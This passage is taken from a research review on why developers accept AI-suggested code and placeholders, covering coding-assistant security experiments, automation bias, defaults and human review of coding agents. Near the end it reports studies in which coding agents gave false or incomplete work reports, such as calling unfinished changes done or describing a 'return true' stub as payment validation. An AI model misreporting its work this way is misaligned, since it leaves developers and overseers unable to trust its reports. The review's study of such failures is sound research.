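Each person in the smaller group counts for seven percentage points, so these gaps are imprecise. According to the paper's summary, people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", but an analysis of all five tasks together, adjusted for experience and security training, gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05 for statistical significance. The evidence is clearer for some mistakes. On the database task, 36% of people with the assistant left their code open to SQL injection, where an attacker types text that the database runs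 as a command, compared with 7% of those without it.

On the signing task, the assistant often chose code libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure. One participant received code that lacked the line for loading such a library. An error message revealed the omission, so the participant added the line, wrote some tests, and submitted the answer when it passed them. This fairly careful checking missed the unsafe library because using it caused no error.

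On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. Within the assisted group, the people who trusted the assistant most tended to do worst. On the folder task, those with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant to produce secure code at 1.5 out of 5 on average, and those with insecure answers at 4. This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because someone who knows about security may both distrust the assistant and write safer code.

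Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reported a more reassuring result in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, with 11 functions for tasks such as adding, swapping and saving items. Only half of the students received code completions, which came from another Codex model. Three researchers then counted the security bugs without knowing which group had written the code. The group with completions had fewer bugs per line, and up to 22% fewer severe ones.

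The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not worse than the alternative's by more than a set margin. They set the margin at 10% more severe bugs per line. The completions passed this test for functions that compiled, meaning the computer could turn them into a runnable program (p = 0.04). They narrowly failed it for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06). The experiment therefore puts a rough limit on the harm in this one task but does not show that there was none.

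### Why the two results differ

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In most of the Python and JavaScript tasks, security depended on one or two choices, such as which cipher or library to use. If the assistant chose badly, the whole answer was insecure, even though it looked finished. In C, the danger comes mainly from mishandling memory, for example by copying a long text into a space that is too small. Students can make such mistakes on many different lines, and they make plenty without an assistant's help.

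Sandoval and colleagues traced the origin of 564 bugs in the assisted group's code. The students had written 60% of the lines and 63% of the bugs, so the model's code was about as buggy as theirs. Replacing some of a student's lines with the model's would therefore not change the result much. The C task in Perry and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. They found no clear difference in security on that task, and nobody copied the assistant's output directly, partly because it kept answering in JavaScript or Go.

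The choice of measure also matters. Bugs per line favoured the students with completions, but other ways of counting the same bugs did not:

| Severe bugs in functions that compiled | With completions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 204 | 139 |
| Total severe bugs | 451 | 290 |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The assisted group had many more bugs in total because it produced more functions that compiled. It also wrote more lines, and a longer program with the same number of bugs has fewer bugs per line. Perry and colleagues instead graded whole answers, so one insecure choice made an answer count as insecure, regardless of its length.

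Both experiments used Codex models from 2022, which much stronger models have since replaced. The results still help show how people check code, but they are poor evidence of what a current tool would suggest.

### Newer models and working developers

Two experiments published in 2026 used newer models and experienced developers. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professionals through a freelancing site. Each did one Java task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and a different one without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a Gmail account, with the owner's permission.

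With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working Gmail program, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 in 62 minutes without it. But no program in either group was fully secure, even though the developers knew that the researchers would assess security, so that measure can't show whether Copilot helped or harmed. The counts of individual faults were also nearly equal. For example, 18 developers with Copilot and 19 without it either used an outdated version of the encryption standard or did not specify a version.

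Most developers did not notice. When asked after each task whether they had solved it securely, they disagreed in only 11 of 88 cases, 3 with Copilot and 8 without. The lower count with Copilot is consistent with the overconfidence in the Codex experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Java library's default settings seem to have mattered more than Copilot did. When a program connects to a server, the library checks by default that a recognised authority issued the server's certificate. Only 3 of the 44 developers replaced this check with one that accepts any certificate. The library does not check by default that the certificate belongs to the intended server, and none of the 44 added that check.

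*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 159 developers. One third used no AI, one third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one third used the paid version. The developers wrote part of a small Python web application where users could register, log in, and add or delete links. The researchers gave each working program one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided.

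The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, though they favoured Gemini. The averages also conceal an uneven pattern:

| Weakness | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 11% |
| Running code that a user types into a form | 79% | 76% |
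| Accepting requests the user never meant to send | 96% | 95% |
| Failing to check what users enter | 83% | 84% |

About five extra years of general programming experience raised the odds of avoiding a weakness by 23%. (One sentence in the paper gives 43%, but its table supports the lower figure.) Security experience did not clearly help. Among users of paid Gemini, developers without it scored higher than those with it, at 2.68 compared with 2.00. Jost and colleagues suggest that the less experienced developers may have relied more on Gemini's output. One user of the free version admitted to being "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to judge the code. If the explanation is right, relying on Gemini helped these developers because its method of storing passwords was safer than the ones they knew.

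The same reliance can do harm when the suggestions are bad. Jost and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which 30 professionals worked with coding tools, some of which had a hidden bias towards insecure suggestions. Developers with the biased tools were more likely to write insecure code. They also describe a study of 25 people in which Copilot users wrote more secure code on the harder of two C tasks, with no effect on the easier one. The effect of accepting a suggestion depends on how it compares with what the developer would have written, and the quality of both varies from task to task.

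### Preferring a tool without gaining from it

Developers' opinions of a tool are an unreliable guide to its benefits. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, had 24 participants do one Python task with Copilot and another with the editor's ordinary code completion. Copilot did not significantly reduce the time they took or increase their success rate. Most still preferred it for everyday programming, because it often gave them a useful starting point and saved them from searching online. But they had difficulty understanding, editing and debugging its code, which used up some of the time they had saved.

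With only 24 people, the 2022 experiment could have missed a real time saving, and some participants ran out of time before finishing. Later experiments have found large savings. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how easily developers can maintain AI-assisted code, describes a six-week experiment with about 100 people at ANZ Bank. Those with an assistant finished their tasks 42.3% faster on average. The Gmail task had a similar result.

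The gap between preference and benefit still matters for placeholders. A developer feels the convenience of a suggestion immediately, but the problems it causes may appear much later or affect somebody else. An empty image description takes none of the developer's time, so even judging their own productivity accurately would not help them notice it.

### Beginners who cannot read the code

Checking a suggestion is harder for people still learning to program. In *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), Prather and colleagues watched 19 students use Copilot for the first time while building the game Minesweeper for an introductory course. Most thought it would help them write code faster, but they also worried about not understanding the code and becoming reliant on the tool. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues report in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) that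 many of the students mistakenly accepted incorrect code.

Prather and colleagues later used observation and eye tracking to study 21 students programming with AI tools. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* that 20 of the students finished the task, but that those who struggled along the way overestimated their ability. Prather's group called this an "illusion of competence". The finished programs alone would not have shown the difference between these students and the ones who understood their code.

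Zi and colleagues then tested comprehension directly, with 32 students who had completed one introductory course. The students read a description of a small function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read a function that Code Llama, an open model from Meta, had written to fit the description, and predicted its output for the same inputs. Half of the functions contained bugs, and the researchers had warned the students to expect some. To pass each part, a student had to get all three predictions right.

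The students passed 59% of the description parts but only 32.5% of the code parts, or 52 out of 160. Even after showing that they understood the description, they failed the code part 58% of the time. They did significantly better when the code was correct.

Unfamiliar code was the most common difficulty. Of the 32 students, 18 met Python features they did not know, and 13 met unfamiliar library functions. One was puzzled by `word[::-1]`, a compact way to reverse a word, and had "never seen two colons used like that before". The model, trained on professional code, wrote in a professional style, while the course had taught longer, plainer forms. The researchers found no clear effect of comments in the code or of a student's previous use of AI.

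The students also assumed that the code did what the description said. At least once, 29 of the 32 predicted the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Only three of them said afterwards that they had made this assumption. Zi and colleagues attribute the assumption to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking it, though a student who couldn't follow the code might also have used the description as a best guess.

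The 32.5% is not an estimate of the share of faulty suggestions that beginners would catch. The students could not run the code, as they could in ordinary work, and some noticed that a function was wrong but could not predict its exact output. Placeholders also need less tracing than a sorting function. Still, a beginner who asks for described images and reads the answer this way could see an `alt` attribute and assume it contains a description.

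### Scientists who write code

Many people who write code at work have had little training in it. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 868 scientists who program for their research. (This is a different team from the one that tested Copilot with TODO comments.) Nearly all worked at American universities, and the largest group was graduate students. Among those who used AI for programming, 64% relied mainly on ChatGPT, and most worked in a web browser, so they copied and pasted the code into their projects.

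The survey asked about four practices that help catch mistakes: automated testing, review by colleagues, version control (which records every change) and continuous integration (which runs checks whenever someone changes the code). At least 191 respondents hadn't heard of any of them. Testing was particularly rare. For each of the three kinds of test in the survey, fewer than half of the people familiar with it used it regularly.

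The scientists who used AI tools also rated statements such as "I complete programming tasks faster when using this tool", and the average rating was 3.9 out of 5. Those with less programming experience felt more productive, as did those who used the four practices less. Experience made the most difference among those who rarely used the practices. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that experienced scientists without formal checks may have learned to examine generated code more critically.

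The number of lines a person usually accepted at once was the best single predictor of reported productivity, which was highest among those who accepted more than 100 lines at a time. One questionnaire statement was about producing more lines of code, which could have created the link, but removing it only lowered the correlation from 0.31 to 0.28. The researchers conclude that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than how much they validate.

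Relying on code suggestions could plausibly lead to worse code, but the survey can't confirm it. Nobody examined the scientists' code, and the number of lines they accepted at a time explained only about a tenth of the variation in perceived productivity. Beginners may really gain the most from these tools. Some respondents also said they accepted long project skeletons because they planned to rewrite them.

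Relying on an assistant may also weaken the skills needed to find mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by researchers at Anthropic, who concluded that using a conversational assistant "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities".

### How these experiments treat placeholders

Most of these experiments score code as working or broken, or as secure or insecure, and placeholders don't fit these categories well. Perry and colleagues put blank answers and some calls to nonexistent functions in a separate category, so obviously unfinished answers did not count as insecure.

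Sandoval and colleagues gave students a file in which every function was a stub that only reported failure. Some of the tests gave a function invalid input and expected it to report failure, so an untouched stub passed them. The researchers counted a pass only if the student had changed the function, but ordinary test suites rarely have such a rule. Stubs also add few bugs to a security count, because code that does nothing has few ways to mishandle memory.

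Some of the faults in the 2026 experiments are closer to missing content. All 44 Java developers left out the check on the server's identity, and about 95% of the Python programs lacked protection against requests that the user never meant to send. Somebody has to add these protections, and the program runs without them. Gemini users did better mainly on password storage and database commands, which the task required them to write in some form. This suggests that a coding tool may improve the code a task requires without adding the code that people can leave out. Image descriptions can also be left out, but a developer can at least notice an empty `alt`, unlike these missing protections.

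Mousavi and colleagues also observed a participant who claimed to know a great deal about security and told Copilot to act as a security expert and write the encrypted connection. Copilot wrote a true placeholder that accepted any certificate, and advised replacing it "with a proper implementation for production use". When the participant asked Copilot to double-check the code's security, it replaced the placeholder with the library's normal check. Another participant, on the Gmail task, also asked for a security review and received advice on storing credentials safely, but finished without acting on it. The paper does not report how often Copilot supplied placeholders or how many of them the developers replaced.

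## What in human thinking makes a suggested value easy to accept?

A developer who keeps `alt=""` on the flood photograph may have trusted the tool, thought that checking wasn't worth the time, taken the empty string as advice, meant to come back and forgotten, or never known what the attribute was for. Psychologists have studied all of these explanations, though mostly with people who were not programming. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions about which placeholders developers will keep.

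### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking it, can cause two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow an aid's wrong instruction without verifying it or despite evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on a computer's advice. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it, as when a pilot overlooks a falling fuel reading because no alarm sounded.

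*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that each required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

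The aid stayed silent during six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, although the students thought, on average, that the aid gave the right instruction 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%.

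*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, gives attention a central role. People doing several tasks at once tend to stop watching the one a machine seems to be handling. According to the review, automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and training or instructions do not prevent it.

An unreplaced placeholder resembles an error of omission, because nothing flags it. The resemblance is closest when a developer relies on an accessibility checker. The checker passes `alt=""`, so the developer gets no warning, like a student whose aid gave no alert. If automation bias applies here, developers with a checker would overlook more empty descriptions than developers who have to inspect every image themselves.

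A coding assistant differs from Skitka's aid because it writes the code instead of monitoring it, so accepting an empty string from an assistant is closer to an error of commission. But automation bias should also make people follow a tool's correct instructions, and the participants in the 16-person accessibility study ignored Copilot's advice to adjust the descriptions. Automation bias therefore explains accepting a bare `alt=""` better than it explains ignoring a comment like "Add your text here".

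The best evidence from programmers is the laboratory experiment with secretly biased coding tools. Professionals made errors of commission in that experiment, but it does not show whether they overlook missing content.

### The effort of correcting a suggestion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on advanced AI, says that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people take mental shortcuts. Participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

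*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong on purpose. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

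Participants who had to type in the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect. They let more real errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% in the other group. A fuller statistical analysis found no difference in accuracy. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work as weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions only the errors that people left uncorrected, which makes the effect sound more harmful than it was.

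Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than the extra typing did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI at least a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably let more errors through. This doesn't prove that their attitudes caused the errors, because the experiment didn't assign attitudes at random. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong did no better or worse on the rest than those whose first three were all right. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

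The result still suggests one reason placeholders survive. A developer can keep `alt=""` by doing nothing, but replacing it means writing a sentence. The crowdworkers could copy the right figure from the table in front of them, whereas a developer may have to open the photograph, work out what it shows and ask someone which bridge it is. If extra effort puts people off correcting a value, the developer's task should put them off more. The experiment compared only two levels of effort, though, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect grows.

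### When is checking worth the cost?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, often without realizing it, and accept what the tool offers when the benefit seems too small to justify the effort.

In one experiment, crowdworkers solved mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one exit for each maze. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were on their own. The experiment measured how often participants accepted the AI's wrong suggestions.

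Participants accepted more of the AI's wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones, because bigger mazes take longer to solve. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer when the AI also highlighted its route. A wrong route passed through a wall, so they could check the answer by tracing the route instead of solving the maze. Highlighting made no clear difference in the smaller mazes. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, presumably because following it was nearly as much work as finding the exit.

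In another version, the line changed colour after passing through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. In an experiment with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of their participants a bonus, but it made no difference. Their offer was weaker, at £0.75 for only the most accurate tenth of participants. Some of the errors were also hard to recognise, and a bonus can't help people see an error they don't understand.

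The cost of checking can be worked out for code. Let *p* be the chance that a fault is present, *L* the time the developer will lose later if the fault stays, and *c* the time it takes to check. If a check always finds the fault, it is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Visible layout fault | Missing image description |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault (*p*) | 20% | 50% |
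| Developer's later loss if it stays (*L*) | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Expected benefit of checking (*p* × *L*) | 6 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | 0.1 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Worth it for the developer? | Yes | No |

The missing description is the more likely fault, but the developer has little reason to look for it. Colleagues complain about a broken layout and it has to be fixed, but the developer may never hear about a missing description. Even a developer who noticed it might leave it, since writing one could take longer than the one minute at stake.

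The result changes if the calculation includes other people. Suppose 100 blind readers would each lose a minute trying to find out what the photograph shows. Checking still takes the developer two minutes, but its expected benefit rises by 50 minutes. Leaving the placeholder therefore wastes time overall, even though it is sensible for the developer.

This account fits what the students in the accessibility study did, since they checked how the page looked but not how it sounded. But almost any behaviour will fit if the drawbacks and benefits are chosen afterwards to match it. A proper test has to set them in advance. The maze experiments did this, but their participants were not programmers.

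The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites one study in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. A developer in a hurry would be expected to check less, because each minute matters more, but rushed people may instead ignore the aid and do what they already know.

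### Defaults that look like recommendations

In psychology, a default is the option people get if they do nothing. A company can enrol its employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, or enrol only those who opt in. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out and opt-in arrangements.

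On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, conventionally considered a medium-sized effect. For yes-or-no choices, the difference averaged 27 percentage points, the equivalent of uptake rising from 40% to 67%. The results varied widely. The effect was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and clearly negative in two.

Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three channels through which a default may work:

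- **Endorsement:** people take the default as advice from whoever set it.
- **Ease:** keeping the default takes less effort than changing it.
- **Endowment:** people feel that they already have the default option, so they compare the alternatives with it and are reluctant to give it up.

*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2006) offers evidence for endorsement. In its four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, people saw the default as the recommended course of action, and policymakers' choice of default could reveal their own attitudes. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* repeated three of the experiments with 602 Americans and confirmed the findings. It also added a condition with no default, which participants thought was closer to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling.

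To find out which channels matter most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each study's design would trigger each channel. Defaults had larger effects in studies rated higher for endorsement or endowment. Ease made no detectable difference, but it hardly varied across the studies. Governments sometimes change how easy it is to opt out. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

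The average effect may be too high if researchers tended to publish only successful experiments. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. A later analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimated the effect of defaults at 0.58 standard deviations, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.00. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of experiments on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. After correcting for selective publication, it found no evidence that nudges work in general. Defaults are only one kind of nudge, so this does not refute the default effect, but it is a reason not to rely on its exact size.

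All three channels could apply to a working default such as `debug=True`. The developer may assume that the tool chose a sensible setting, changing it takes a little effort, and switching it off means giving up the detailed error reports. If default effects apply here, most developers would keep whichever setting the tool writes. The closest evidence from programmers is the experiment with Java developers, who mostly left the library's settings alone. But every developer had the same library, so the experiment didn't test how they would have responded to different defaults.

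The explanation fits placeholders less well. Nobody loses anything by giving up an empty description, so endowment hardly applies. A comment such as "Add your text here" also makes clear that the value is not a recommendation. Without the comment, an empty `alt` could look like advice that the image needs no description, but people seem to read a default of not acting as closer to no advice at all. People in the experiments on defaults also usually knew they had a decision to make, whereas a developer who accepts forty lines of code may not know that one of them contains a choice.

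### Forgetting the last step

Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, studied post-completion errors, which seem to happen when a procedure has a step left after the person has achieved the main goal. In their example, someone withdraws money from a cash machine and leaves the card behind.

The proposed cause is the limited capacity of working memory, which keeps track of what a person is currently doing. Wanting the cash helps a person remember each step. Once they have it, the goal no longer helps, and they can easily forget to take back their card, especially if they have other things to remember. People can make this error even when they know the procedure perfectly. Many cash machines now return the card before the money, so no step remains once the person has the cash.

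Replacing a placeholder is often a step that remains after the main goal is complete. For example, a developer who wants a photograph on the page sees it appear once the tool writes the code, but its description still has to be written. If post-completion error explains why placeholders remain, they should survive even when developers know about them and intend to replace them. Developers should also forget more placeholders when something interrupts them just after the page starts to work.

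Programmers sometimes forget the final step of a task, which is called a post-completion error. *Post-completion error in software development* (Huang, 2016) reports an experiment in which about 42% of the programmers made the same error of this kind. They were writing their own code, so the experiment didn't measure how often programmers forget to replace a value that a tool wrote.

The explanation seems strongest for developers who accept code and plan to check it later. It also fits the comment `Set debug=False for production`, since the application has to work long before anyone publishes it. It fits the accessibility study less well, because writing a description was a main part of the image task rather than a leftover step.

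### Not knowing that anything is missing

The explanations so far all depend on the developer being able to recognise the placeholder as a fault. A developer who does not know what alt text does has no reason to think anything is missing from `alt=""`, because it looks like ordinary HTML syntax and the page works.

Beck and colleagues found that participants caught far fewer of the errors that required understanding than of those anyone could see. They caught 82% of errors in which two digits of a figure had been confused, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. But when the figure broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions, they caught only 31%, even though a summary of the rules was on the screen. The experiment used few tables, so one unusually difficult table could account for some of the gap.

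Participants apparently did not slow down when figures were wrong, spending an average of 54 seconds on screens with wrong figures and 55 seconds on screens with correct ones. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Missing knowledge can therefore make people reject good values as well as accept bad ones. For example, a developer who only half understands the rules on alt text might write a description for every decorative border, when the correct value is empty.

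If missing knowledge is the main cause, more time or money should make little difference, while a short demonstration of a screen reader should help a lot. The evidence from programmers fits this explanation but does not establish it. Many participants in the accessibility study and the Code Llama reading test lacked relevant knowledge, but neither study taught the missing facts to a randomly chosen group and compared that group with the rest.

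### Is it bias or a sensible use of time?

Much of this acceptance may be a reasonable choice rather than a bias. A developer who checked every line a tool wrote would lose the time it had saved. If the suggestions are usually right, it makes sense to check them lightly and accept a few mistakes.

Skitka's experiment gives this argument some support. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 it got wrong. If the only choice was between using the aid uncritically and having no aid, using it was better.

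But the students could have used the aid and still watched the gauges. If they were saving attention for something more useful, their joystick control should have improved, but the researchers found no significant difference. Students with the aid also said that the work was just as hard and that they had tried just as hard. The errors do not seem to have helped them, so they are hard to explain as a way of saving attention or effort. However, the students were taking part for course credit, and no real aircraft was at risk.

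Low stakes may explain much of the evidence for automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. In studies where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This seems to conflict with the older review's conclusion that experts are biased too, but both could be true if experts are less biased than crowdworkers.

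The economy argument also has a weakness specific to placeholders. A sensible person with little time would check the places where the tool usually fails, and placeholders are often in known places, sometimes marked by a comment. Searching a file for `alt=""` takes a few seconds. A developer who knows that Copilot leaves image descriptions empty, cares about them and still doesn't look is not saving much time. For a developer who doesn't know or doesn't care, leaving them empty may be rational.

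An experiment could separate these explanations. Developers would add photographs to a news site, and all of them would receive the same code with the same empty descriptions. The researchers would then change one condition at a time, at random, and count how many descriptions the developers filled in:

| Explanation | Change that should lead to more descriptions | Evidence from programmers so far |
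|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The code comes from a colleague's template instead of an AI tool | An experiment with insecure suggestions, but not with placeholders |
| Cost of checking | Each photograph appears beside its line of code, or each good description earns money | No direct test |
| Default effect | The code has no `alt` value, and the developer has to choose "decorative" or write a description | Observation of developers keeping a library's settings |
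| Post-completion error | A reminder appears just before the developer submits the page | An experiment on ordinary programming, without AI |
| Missing knowledge | The developer first hears a page through a screen reader | Observation and reading tests |

Some changes would affect more than one cause. A reminder, for example, also tells an uninformed developer that descriptions matter. To separate these causes, the researchers could give the reminder both to people who had heard the screen reader and to people who had not. If it helped only those who had heard it, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

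To distinguish automation bias from sensible use of time, the researchers would also need to vary how often the tool left a description empty, and let the developers learn this from practice. Developers who were using their time sensibly would check more when the tool left more gaps, and would check nearly everything when checking took almost no effort and mistakes had serious consequences. Developers with automation bias would keep missing gaps under those conditions, and would miss more of them in code from an AI tool than in the same code from a colleague.

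The experiment should also record what developers thought before they saw the code. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often a person abandons a correct judgement after seeing a wrong suggestion. The researchers could show developers the photographs first and ask which ones need a description. If someone picked out the flood photograph and then submitted it with `alt=""`, ignorance could not be the reason. A recording of the screen or of the developer's eye movements could then help show whether the developer had looked at the line.

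## Has the move to coding agents made review weaker?

With code completion, developers can read each suggestion before pressing Tab to accept it, even if they choose not to. With a coding agent, they see the work only when the agent stops. They then have a running program, a plain-language summary and a diff of the added and deleted lines.

Suppose a developer at a local news site asks an agent to build a photo gallery for a story about a flood. The agent creates the page, adds twelve photographs with empty descriptions (`alt=""`), runs the project's tests and reports that the gallery is ready. The developer hasn't pressed Tab to accept any of those descriptions, as they would with autocomplete. If they approve the whole change at once, they accept all twelve.

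Losing the chance to read each line may matter little if developers weren't reading closely before. The students in the 16-person accessibility study, for example, kept empty descriptions in code that they had pasted in themselves. Two 2026 studies looked in detail at how people oversee agents and found where review fails, but neither had a comparison group using code completion, so we can't tell from them how much review has changed.

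### What the agent's report leaves out

A developer who doesn't read the diff relies on the agent's summary. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's work can be recovered from its reports. Across 37 coding tasks, they asked 4,799 questions about the state of the work. Readers with the full record of the agent's actions recovered 92.7% of the answers, while readers with only its reports recovered 52%. A routine report can omit failed attempts, workarounds and unresolved risks.

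The agents themselves could answer 93.6% of the questions. A developer could therefore probably find out about the gallery's empty descriptions by asking the agent, but would have to think of the question first.

Agents' reports on their work can also be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared 435 randomly sampled reports with the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The paper also describes agents that reported unfinished work as done. One agent listed a button among "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip, the small explanation that appears when a user points at something. It had made the tooltip available to that part of the program but had never attached it to the button. Another agent had to replace text boxes with a dropdown menu. It changed one form and reported "All changes are in place",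 although other controls on the page still had text boxes.

The study does not count how many false claims involved stubs or sample data, but an agent can easily make one about a stub. An agent that writes an `isPaymentValid` function containing only `return true` can report that it added payment validation, and a developer who looks for the function will find it.

### Thirty-six people and an agent with planted faults

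*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how well people check an agent's work. It began with interviews with 12 regular AI users. One said they did not go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working", and another scrolled through YouTube while the agent ran.

The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. The tasks resembled work on gym software, such as merging class times or ordering a waiting list. An agent wrote each function directly into the file. In two tasks, its code was correct. In two others, the code had a visible fault that made the supplied automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements.

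The code had to pass the checks before participants could move on, but participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the task description.

In one task, the function had to total each member's charges, and the silent defect made it ignore refunds. If a member paid $50 and then received a $50 refund, the total should have been zero, but the code gave $50. Anyone who tried that example could have seen the fault, but rerunning the supplied example might not have shown it.

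Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, which could mean they were reading or thinking. The extra time doesn't prove that slower checking works, because repairing a fault also takes time. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

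People who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed.

The defects varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the billing defect in 9 of 12 cases but the class times defect in only 1 of 12. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

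### Where the checking broke down

Few participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the required automatic checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each case, which shows how the 43 failures came about:

| What the participant did | Defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
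| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In two thirds of the failures, the participant never tested a particular requirement. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code without specifying what to look for. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example left out a requirement about capital letters, tested that requirement, and saw the code fail.

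After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They did extra checks about as often, but chose relevant checks more often and understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence hardly changed, going from an average of 4.17 before the feedback to 4.09 after it.

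A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the paper's other totals imply one more success than these two figures include, so the second figure could be 2 of 11. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-lived effect suggestive. If it is real, an error caused by an undefined `imgAlt` might make a developer examine the agent's next piece of work closely, but not the one after that.

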